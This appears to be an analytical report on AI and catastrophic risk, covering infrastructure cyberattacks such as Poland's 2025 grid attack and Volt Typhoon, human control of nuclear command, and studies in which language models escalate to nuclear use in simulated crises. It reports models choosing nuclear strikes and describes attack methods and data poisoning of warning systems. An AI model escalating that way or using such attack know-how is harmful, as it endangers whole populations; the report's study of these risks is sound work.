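| Poland, December 2025 | No reported power cut | None | Disabled remote control at 30 or more wind and solar farms |
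| Volt Typhoon, disclosed 2023 | Nobody, as far as is known | None | Hidden access to American infrastructure, in some cases for at least five years |

The attackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015, whom the American and British governments later identified as Russian military intelligence, had been inside the power companies' networks for months. The companies restored power quickly because they could still send crews to the substations to switch it back on by hand. A year later the attackers had automated much of the work, without AI, but caused a shorter outage. The security company Dragos argued in 2019 that they had meant to do much more harm by disabling protective devices, so that engineers would damage the equipment when they restored power by hand, but had made errors. If Dragos is right, the plan failed because the attackers lacked specialist skill that AI might one day supply.

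The Colonial Pipeline attack lasted longest and was the least sophisticated. A criminal gang got in with a stolen password and locked the company's office computers. Colonial then shut down the pipeline itself, partly because it feared the intruders would reach the controls. Motorists panic-bought fuel, and many petrol stations ran out. The gang skipped four of the five stages and still disrupted a region's fuel supply for days, so the calculation above understates the danger from attacks that lead managers to shut systems down as a precaution. But precautionary shutdowns are easier to prevent, for example by ensuring that a company can run its pipeline safely when its office systems are down.

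The Polish attack is the best recent guide to what a state can do. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy. The attackers wrecked control equipment at the farms, which kept generating electricity, but grid operators could no longer monitor or control them remotely. At the heat and power plant, where intruders had been active on and off since March, security software blocked the attempt to erase the company's data.

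The attackers got far enough to interrupt generation at the farms, but CERT Polska concluded that losing all 30 at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid, because together they supplied too little of its power. Software can't remove that physical limit, although an attacker who could reach 300 farms might destabilise the grid. Reaching many sites was easier than the independent-stages calculation suggests, because farms used the same kinds of equipment, often with its factory-set passwords, and companies in the industry commonly reuse passwords across sites.

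The attackers seem to have used a fairly simple script at the substations, which gave up on a section of the network after one failure. An AI agent might have tried something else. This suggests that AI could realistically help attackers do more damage across many similar, poorly protected sites, even if they learn nothing new about power engineering.

In August CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the attackers had also targeted a second heat plant that day, which supplies 50,000 residents. *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a method of entry that investigators had not seen in any earlier attack. The analysis took more than three months, so the first account of such an incident may be incomplete. Investigators also disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's FSB security service, while ESET and Dragos named a different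 group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft exposed a Chinese state group that it named Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI said the group had broken into the office networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. They judged with high confidence that it was positioning itself to reach the control systems and disrupt them in a crisis. The group mostly used stolen logins and tools already on the victims' computers, which made its activity hard to distinguish from a legitimate administrator's.

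The agencies base their case largely on the group's choice of targets. A small water utility has few secrets worth stealing, so spying is a poor explanation for breaking into one and staying. Dragos later reported that the group had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, and had collected information about its operating procedures and the layout of its grid, which an attacker would need in order to understand the plant.

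China denies the accusation, and nobody has shown publicly that the group could have turned off the power in Littleton or anywhere else. But the group had plenty of time, which the attackers who cut power in Ukraine also needed. AI could reduce the work of keeping such footholds and sorting through stolen documents, even at small utilities that once would not have been worth an expert's time. Many local outages on the same day could leave a country short of repair crews and spare parts.

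### The November outages

The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026) reports that at least eight American systems failed between 12 and 17 November 2026. Officials found no sign of a coordinated attack, but the outages were larger than most of the attacks above.

Microsoft's email and office services went down on 12 November for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). *Major banks go down in America's everything-is-broken era* (Rahmanan, 2026) reported that the outage affected customers in more than 70 countries and territories. Microsoft (2026) traced it to a hidden defect that made servers stop responding under heavy load. At the time, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another service had moved onto the same servers, and North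 America was at its busiest. Microsoft said its systems could normally have handled these three conditions together.

The next afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country from about 3:30 to 8:15. *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (Halldale, 2026) attributes the halt to about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the 22 centres that control long-distance air traffic. A contractor had been installing a router at one of the two sites that sent the excess traffic. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all landed safely. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the halt. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the halt as a precaution, so here too the people in charge stopped the service for safety.

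Chase bank, United Airlines, Apple and the NSA had problems over the following days. The only confirmed attack that week, on the software company Optimizely, affected fewer than 5 per cent of its customers.

Many people suspected hackers anyway, and officials didn't always dispel the suspicion. Newsday's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that the failures were unrelated, then added that an unnamed technical expert who had briefed him suspected AI. AI more plausibly contributed indirectly, through the rushed security work that VandeHei and Allen linked to most of the failures. Senator Warner said the evidence so far suggested this.

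The published causes only weakly support this. Microsoft's defect dated from July, the FAA's contractor was replacing old copper wire, Chase blamed a software bug, and the NSA cited planned maintenance. Some of that maintenance may have included urgent security fixes, but none of these organisations has said so. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had "fully explained anything" (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026).

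Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, called the outages "gentle" and warned that adversaries would try to do on purpose what a contractor had done by accident (Backus (2026), in *Tech outages are “gentle” compared to what could come*). He is right that they show how much damage one small fault can do. But the contractor already had legitimate access to the network, which an attacker would first have to gain. The FAA's fault also stopped once the contractor blocked two sites, whereas an attacker might have started again from a third site. The outages are therefore weak evidence of how easy such an attack would be, but better evidence of how much would stop working if one succeeded.

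### How one failure becomes several

A failure can spread when working equipment takes over the load of broken equipment. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second, and 800 arrive every second. If two servers fail, the other eight get 100 each, which is their limit. If a third fails, the remaining seven get about 114 each and soon fail as well. Microsoft's systems also moved traffic automatically when servers stopped responding, and at the worst point more than 80 per cent of the servers in the affected gateway were out of service. Power grids can fail similarly when one line goes down and the others have to carry its current.

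Failures spread between sectors mostly because one service needs another. In Texas in February 2021, power cuts during a freeze stopped some gas facilities, which reduced the fuel for gas-fired power stations and made the power cuts worse. Banks also depend on each other. U.S. Bank said in November that its own systems were fine but payments involving another institution might be late. Shared suppliers add to the problem. Sean Connery, a security executive quoted by Backus, said that a failed router or a bad setting can do as much harm as a sophisticated cyberattack when too many services rely on it.

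Because essential services have backup power, the length of a power cut matters as much as its size. In a hypothetical city, mobile phone masts have batteries for 8 hours, the waterworks has generator fuel for 24 and the main hospital has enough for 72. All three would keep running through a cut like Ukraine's in 2015, but a four-day cut would shut them all down, and repair crews would lose mobile service on the first day. Attackers who can keep a disruption going for days could therefore do far more harm than those who can only start one, which makes manual operation and spare parts unusually valuable defences.

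### Keeping AI under human control in the plant

Operators are also putting AI into their own plants. On 3 December 2025, CISA and Australia's cyber security agency published guidance on this with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies accept that AI can be useful, for example to predict when a generator will need repairs, but advise operators to ask first whether an established tool would do the job.

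The agencies are firmest about safety. Large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant, they wrote, because such models can invent plausible but false information. They want operators to keep several things in human hands:

- active control of equipment, which AI should have only in limited cases without a human in the loop
- the ability to bypass the AI and return to ordinary automation or manual operation
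- the skills to run the plant without AI, and to check its output against other sensors or the operators' own senses
- the power to turn off AI features that suppliers build into equipment

The agencies also recommend that plants send data out to an AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back in, because intruders could use that connection to reach the plant's controls. They warn that gathering a plant's operating data in one place could help an attacker plan more precise physical damage, so the data needs protection too.

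CISA and its partners warn that human oversight has limits. When AI directly controls equipment, a problem may get worse before the operator notices it, and false alarms can wear people out. Suppose AI checks 1,000 pumps a month, two of which are about to fail. If it catches both but also raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the healthy pumps, about ten of its twelve alarms will be wrong, and a busy operator may start to ignore them. The agencies therefore tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

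This is good advice, and much of it would also help against human attackers. Operators in Ukraine used manual skills to restore power in 2015, and the dependence argument predicts that AI will erode those skills. But the guidance is voluntary, and training people for a rare emergency costs money every year. Small utilities have the least to spend and are probably also the easiest to attack.

### Signs that the barrier has fallen

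Governments could better judge whether AI has made physical damage easier by requiring utilities to report how far each intruder got. More break-ins alone would not show that it has, and neither would another precautionary shutdown like Colonial's. Suppose 1,000 break-ins into office networks in one year lead to 50 intrusions into control networks and two disruptions of a plant. If the figures rise to 3,000, 150 and six, attacks are more common, but a break-in is no more likely to disrupt a plant than before. If 1,000 break-ins and 50 intrusions instead lead to 20 disruptions, it has become much easier for intruders in a control network to disrupt a plant. The counts would have to include failed attacks, which utilities now have little reason to publicise.

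Investigators could also look at which attackers succeed and how quickly. So far, states have caused most deliberate physical disruption, often after months of preparation. If a criminal gang with no engineers manipulated a plant's controls within days of breaking in, that would be a strong warning, especially if it did the same at several plants with different equipment. Investigators would still need the gang's AI records, or something similar, to rule out a hired expert.

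Tests could give an earlier warning than real attacks. Testers could have a model attack an unfamiliar plant with real controllers, working safety equipment and engineers trying to restore service, then measure how long the disruption lasts. A model that completes a simulated attack on an undefended plant has shown that it can operate the controls. If it could also keep the equipment out of action for days despite the engineers' efforts, at one new plant after another, the physical limits that have kept past attacks short would no longer be much protection.

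## Whether a human in the loop is enough to protect nuclear command

A president who hears that nuclear missiles are on their way may have only minutes to respond. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised or endorsed some form of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Critics doubt this is enough, because AI could mislead a leader well before anyone sends a launch order. Supporters of AI in nuclear command reply that it could also give the leader better information than people can put together in time.

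### From the sensor to the order

American satellites can detect the heat of a missile's rocket engines within about a minute of launch. Ground radars detect the missile some minutes later, once it rises above the horizon. Using two kinds of sensor guards against mistakes, because sunlight that causes a false alarm on a satellite won't normally cause one on radar. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify it as a missile or something else. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor.

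The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for AI to help the officers who assess these signals. The AI would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

The president hears the officers' assessment and chooses from a set of prepared options. AI could estimate each option's effects, or design new options during the crisis, which specialists call adaptive targeting. As far as is publicly known, these uses are still proposals.

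At the last stage, when the order goes out to the crews, the known role of AI is defensive. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, mention work on using AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers. They also say that, at the Pentagon, nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

### What Strategic Command wants

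The leaders of US Strategic Command have sounded keener on AI. General Anthony Cotton, its commander in October 2024, said advanced AI would "provide decision advantage", meaning the ability to understand a situation and act on it before an opponent does. Cotton also wanted AI to help integrate conventional and nuclear forces, but stressed that a human must decide, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*.

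His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help it interpret vast amounts of data. Correll described a "once-in-every-other-generation" modernisation, in which the Pentagon is replacing its nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers and updating their command system while also adopting AI (Salem, *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*). He has also said that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind its decisions and coordinate autonomous systems with human control (GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*).

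Correll's remark to Congress doesn't necessarily contradict Scharre and Depp. Strategic Command does a lot of planning and intelligence work, so AI can be integral to its mission without having any part in a launch. But its leaders have not said publicly which steps AI now performs, so the promises of human control are hard to assess.

### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the official statements. The table gives each statement's key words and the part of the process it most clearly covers.

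| Who and when | Key wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times | Control in general |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | The information behind a decision, and carrying it out |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
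| US law for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the decision |
| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons in general |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | The information behind a decision, and carrying it out |
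| Russia, May 2026 (unofficial translation) | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" | Not specified |

Pakistan has said it supports the principle and urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. The association lists no promise from Israel or North Korea.

The biggest difference is that the 2022 wording includes the word "informing", so it requires people to be involved in the assessment a president reads as well as in the decision. Under the Biden-Xi wording, AI could write the entire assessment, provided that the president then makes the choice. Even under the 2022 wording, an officer who glances at an AI summary and passes it on might count as involved. The clause in the American law would stop a computer from launching missiles without human action, but it doesn't govern what the president hears beforehand.

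In a December 2024 comment to the UN, Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition. That objection is reasonable, but Russia's own term, "decisive role", is just as vague. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds that states have not defined which actions must stay under human oversight. They also disagree on what nuclear command includes. The American definition covers a large set of infrastructure, while China mainly means the software of its technical command systems.

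Chris McGuire, a former US official, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that when he suggested at the White House in 2021 that the United States promise to keep a human in the loop, Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions. He thinks the promise got into the 2022 nuclear policy review almost because those officials had more pressing things to argue about.

Even a strict reading of "human in the loop" allows automation after the first order. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, imagines a president approving one option and autonomous weapons then striking the targets without further approval. No American nuclear weapon works this way now, and Vaddi was thinking about 30 years ahead. McGuire insists that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects leaders to delegate many of the later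 decisions.

The nuclear-armed states have resisted outside attempts to define their promises. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies for achieving this. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Russia said the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first.

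Those votes don't show that any of the nine wants automated launch. The United States objects to UN rules on AI generally. It voted against a broader text on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5 according to the United Nations, and explained that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

### The case that the promise is enough

Christopher Ford, who ran arms control at the State Department in 2020, thinks the promise to keep a human in the loop was easy to make because leaders never wanted to hand over control of nuclear weapons. His *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) calls fully autonomous nuclear weapons "not terribly likely". He argues that if leaders withhold any authority from computers, they will surely withhold this one.

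Ford allows for one exception, the Soviet system known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", which he believes Russia still operates. It was apparently meant to launch the remaining missiles if its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the general staff. According to other accounts, a small crew in a bunker would have made the final decision. Either way, the Soviet Union built Perimeter to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so it is weak evidence that a government would let a machine start a nuclear war.

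Ford also thinks states would be tempted to automate once an all-out nuclear war is under way. A state might then try to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible before the enemy could fire them, a strategy called damage limitation. Speed would matter more than judgment about the enemy's intentions, and leaders might not care much about a promise made in peacetime. Elbridge Colby, who is leading a Pentagon review of nuclear strategy, reportedly wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation, which might make automation less tempting.

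The case for AI rests on a comparison with the present system. A president facing an attack warning now has a few minutes and a short list of prepared plans. If the president wanted to spare a city or add a target, the staff could do little in that time. Ford thinks AI might work out the military effects and likely civilian deaths of a new option quickly enough to be useful. The president would still decide less well than with experienced advisers and several days to think, but an attack warning doesn't allow that much time.

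McGuire makes a similar argument about warning. He calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong because AI could greatly improve detection, but he wants to keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The argument is strong if AI gives people more accurate information and they continue to question it. The history of false alarms suggests that continuing to question the information is at least as important as making it more accurate.

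### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, displays at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning computers. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, learned that they had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes.

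On 3 June 1980, American displays showed incoming missiles again, but the numbers kept changing and differed between command centres. Bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. Engineers later blamed a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar.

In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, a new and partly automated Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he doubted that the Americans would start a war with so few missiles. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning.

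AI might well have caught the 1980 fault, since the displays were inconsistent and software is good at detecting that. The 1979 case would have been harder, because the training scenario was meant to look like a real attack, and a program that read only the processed data might have classified it as one. It helped that officers could bypass the computer and ask the people at the sensors. Petrov relied instead on his idea of how a war would begin. AI has little data from which to learn that kind of judgment, because few nuclear crises have occurred.

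Vaddi thinks the United States has made false alarms of this sort much harder to produce, though still possible, by improving its safeguards over decades. No repeat on the same scale is publicly known, which fits this view, but governments don't publish all their false alarms.

### How often an alarm would be real

Even an excellent warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The chance that an alarm is real is

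(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 per cent. It may be easier to see with whole numbers. Ten million days would contain about 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only 99 of the 1,099 alarms would be real.

The next table changes one or two of these invented figures at a time.

| Case | Daily chance of attack | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
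|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 1 in 100,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 9% |
| AI detects 99.9% of attacks | 1 in 100,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 9% |
| AI cuts false alarms tenfold | 1 in 100,000 | 1 day in 100,000 | 50% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 91% |
| Severe crisis with more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 1,000 | 50% |

Reducing false alarms makes an alarm much more reliable, but better detection barely helps. This supports projects like Northrop Grumman's, which aim to discard false missile tracks. But even after a tenfold reduction in false alarms, an alarm in ordinary times would be no more likely to be real than false, so a leader would still need other evidence before acting.

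The crisis rows are more worrying. Officers have good reason to take an alarm more seriously when war already seems likely, but a crisis may also bring more military exercises, jamming and hacking, which could cause false alarms. Nobody knows the daily chance of attack. If an AI system showed a president "91 per cent", the figure would depend on somebody's guess about how dangerous the week was, and its precision might make that guess look like a measurement.

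### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias, the tendency of people under pressure to accept a computer's advice over their own judgment, could cancel out the benefit of a better warning system. In the example above, officers who caught 95 per cent of the 1,000 false alarms would let 50 through to the leader. If AI removed nine in ten of the false alarms, 100 would remain. But if the officers came to trust the system and caught only half of those, the leader would still receive 50.

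Ford takes this risk seriously. He cites reports that Israeli officers in Gaza sometimes acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a program that suggested people to target. A user of Project Maven, an American targeting system, can reportedly approve 80 targets an hour instead of 30, cutting the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Ford says he can't judge from outside whether either system works badly, and faster approval isn't always careless. Still, a human could formally remain in the loop while no longer adding much.

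Officers who approve dozens of targets a day fall into a routine, but an apparent nuclear attack is so rare and so terrible that they may be more sceptical of the warning, as Petrov was. They may also be less sceptical, because officers who have never seen a real attack have no experience against which to check the machine.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in 2025 that using AI to combine data sources into one picture "may create false confidence" in what leaders see. Kimball (2026) repeats the warning in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons.

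A second sensor is valuable because it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose that, over the same ten million days, radar confirms 99 per cent of the real alarms from the satellites but only 1 in 1,000 of the false ones. That leaves 98 real alarms and one false one, so a confirmed alarm is real 99 per cent of the time. Now suppose that one AI program interprets both feeds and, when it misreads the satellite data as an attack, misreads the radar data the same way half the time. There would still be 98 real alarms, but 500 false ones, and a confirmed alarm would be real only 16 per cent of the time, though it would look the same on the president's screen.

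A fairly simple partial remedy is to keep separate teams and software for each kind of sensor and to show leaders any disagreement between them. That gives up some of the speed and clarity that Strategic Command wants from AI.

### More time or less

Officials who want AI in warning systems say it would give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers take 10 to assess the warning, and the launch order takes eight, the president has 12 minutes to decide. AI that cut the assessment to four minutes would give the president 18. Vaddi says even a few minutes matter a lot.

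Kimball and the General Assembly's resolution warn that AI could instead shorten the time for human judgment. Either outcome is possible, because AI gives the president more time only if procedures reserve the time it saves for deciding. Commanders could otherwise use that time to launch sooner, and a rival who saw this might feel pressure to speed up too. If the crisis also involved fast conventional attacks, there would be many more decisions to make in the same hour.

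The closer two adversaries are, the less time a human has to assess an incoming missile. During the fighting of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to determine whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. If that is accurate, no human assessment could be worth much, and Su and colleagues see a strong incentive for Pakistan to automate more of its response. It would be safer to ensure that enough weapons and leaders survive an attack, so that nobody has to decide in 45 seconds.

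### Attacks on the command system

AI also gives attackers more targets. Someone who corrupted the data used to train a warning system could make it ignore certain threats, and the two RSIS researchers note that nobody might find out until a crisis. An attacker could also feed false information to a system that was working perfectly. In both cases a human would still make the decision, but would base it on information the attacker had manipulated.

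Nuclear command networks are among the most closely protected in the world, and AI may help defenders find weaknesses in them before attackers do. No public evidence shows that the flaws an AI model found in American classified systems in 2026 included any in nuclear systems, or that December's encryption warning affects launch orders. Because these systems are secret, outsiders can't rule out either possibility.

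Kimball is also worried about the plan to integrate conventional and nuclear command, which Cotton presented as an advantage. If both kinds of forces rely on the same networks, an attack meant only to disrupt conventional forces could look like the start of an attack on the nuclear ones. Ford thinks the most serious danger comes from this overlap rather than from nuclear command itself. AI that picks targets to win a conventional war might recommend striking a command centre without taking into account that the centre also controls nuclear missiles. The enemy's leaders might then conclude that they had to use their weapons before they lost them. A promise about nuclear decisions wouldn't apply to the original strike, which used no nuclear weapons.

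### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on having enough weapons survive a surprise attack to strike back, an ability strategists call second-strike capability, so countries hide missiles on submarines and trucks. AI could make these missiles easier to find by sorting through huge amounts of data from satellites, underwater sensors and drones.

Suppose a country has four submarines at sea and an enemy has a 10 per cent chance of locating each one on a given day. The chance of locating all four is 1 in 10,000. If better sensors and AI raise the chance for each submarine to 50 per cent, the chance of locating all four rises to 1 in 16. These figures assume that finding one submarine doesn't help to find the others, but a new method that worked on one might well work on all of them.

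According to Su and colleagues, America's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in a May 2024 report that AI and advanced sensors could threaten American submarines, and proposed truck-mounted missiles as a backup. Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that China and Russia worry about American technology for tracking truck-mounted missiles. Each side seems to regard the other's surveillance as a threat to the nuclear forces it relies on most.

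Vaddi gives the optimistic American view that if a conventional weapon could find and destroy a mobile launcher, the United States would not need to reserve a nuclear weapon for it and might eventually need a smaller arsenal. But the launcher's owner would see that it could lose its deterrent to a conventional attack. It could respond by building more missiles or adopting launch on warning, a policy of firing before the enemy's warheads land. That policy makes false alarms far more dangerous, because a leader who waits for proof of an attack may lose the missiles.

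It is uncertain how soon submarines could become vulnerable. The oceans are vast, and submarines are quiet and can change their behaviour. Nearly all the nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals, but they have many reasons to do so. Fear alone can still do some of the harm, since a government may change its policy because it thinks its submarines will be vulnerable in ten years. Human control over launch does not remove that fear.

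### Making human control checkable

The Arms Control Association says that the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put their promises into practice as of July 2026. Kimball has proposed several more specific rules:

- physically separate AI used for warning from the systems that can launch weapons
- keep AI out of choosing nuclear targets, both in advance and during a war
- require nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their use of AI to a standing group of government experts
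- move away from plans for immediate retaliation

The first rule is probably the easiest to check, because an engineer can see whether two systems share a connection. It would also prevent the simplest disaster, in which a software error launches a missile. But a person would still pass the warning from one system to the other, so separating them wouldn't stop a false alarm that the person believed. The second rule would deny presidents the help that Ford wants them to have, and software that estimates civilian deaths is hard to distinguish from software that recommends a target. The fourth would do the most to reduce the danger from false alarms, though leaders who think their missiles are vulnerable are the least likely to accept it.

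Verification is difficult because governments can't count AI as they count missiles, and a state could change a program the day after an inspection. No government is likely to show its rivals how its nuclear command works. States could still usefully disclose which steps require a person to act and whether leaders can see the original sensor reports, without revealing the system's technical details. Su and colleagues suggest that states start by identifying which features of AI they all find destabilising.

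Public pressure is growing but has so far had little visible effect on the nuclear powers. From 14 to 16 July 2026, Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and staff of AI companies met at the Vatican and issued the Rome Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons, which calls on governments, AI developers and researchers to "act now" (the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026)). On 4 December, at a UN conference, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over all such weapons and warned about AI in nuclear command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026)).

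### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Ford is right that AI should be compared with the present system, which also makes mistakes. Governments could make that comparison with the officers who do the job. Some crews would use AI and others their current tools, and both would face simulated attacks mixed with false alarms based on those of 1979, 1980 and 1983. In some trials, the AI would be set up to give wrong assessments. If the crews with AI passed on fewer false alarms without missing more attacks, even when the AI was confidently wrong, there would be much less reason to worry about undue trust. If they did better only when the AI was right, a human in the loop would offer little protection when the AI was wrong, which is when it matters most. Experiments with language models alone can't answer this because they don't show how people and software behave together.

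Engineers could also test whether a single fault can mislead the analysis of both satellite and radar data. Governments could publish the results as rates without describing the systems.

Evidence about submarines will be harder to get. A navy that learned to track its rival's submarines would have good reason to keep that secret, and the rival might not find out. Outsiders may have to watch for indirect signs, such as a country suddenly changing its patrols or moving to launch on warning, but governments do both for other reasons.

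## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Most experiments on AI and nuclear decisions assign a language model the role of a leader or adviser in a war game and record its choices. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes the alarming headlines that followed, some about "bloodthirsty" AI. The results depend heavily on the rules and instructions. The same model can launch in every run of one game and almost never recommend a strike in another test.

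### Two studies from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one model at a time run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (peace, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times. They scored every action, from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear attack.

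All five models escalated at first, even when the simulation began in peace, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. Nuclear strikes were rare in four of the models. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions. But strikes made up about 7 per cent of the actions of a raw version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual training, in which people rate a model's answers. Its explanation for one strike included the words "We have it! Let's use it." A government would be unlikely to use that version, but Rivera and colleagues point out that a model's safety training is fairly easy to remove.

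That study had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have escalated less. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared experts with language models, though in a game without nuclear weapons. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams facing the same choices, in 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while the newer GPT-4o matched them on only nine.

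The models' simulated discussions were less convincing than their choices. Leaders consult a team partly to hear disagreement, but the imaginary advisers rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing all the advisers as strict pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to their choices.

### Payne's crisis games

Many of the 2026 headlines were about *AI Arms and Influence*, a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London (Payne, 2026). Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.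 They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne ranked the options by number but showed the models only the descriptions.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and strategic nuclear threats in 76 per cent. The first figure counts any action ranked 450 or higher as use. That includes a limited nuclear strike (450), but also a threat against major cities (850) and a final warning (950), neither of which involves firing a weapon. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for threats. The true figure for use is therefore probably below 95 per cent. It is probably still high, because Payne mentions only three cases in which a state made such a threat before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold.

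All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the game's software escalated it, because Payne had built in random accidents to imitate the confusion of war. A forum post mocks the coverage with the title *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. That is accurate for the study, but the ratio can't be applied to the real world because Payne set the accident rate, at 5 to 15 per cent for each nuclear-level action.

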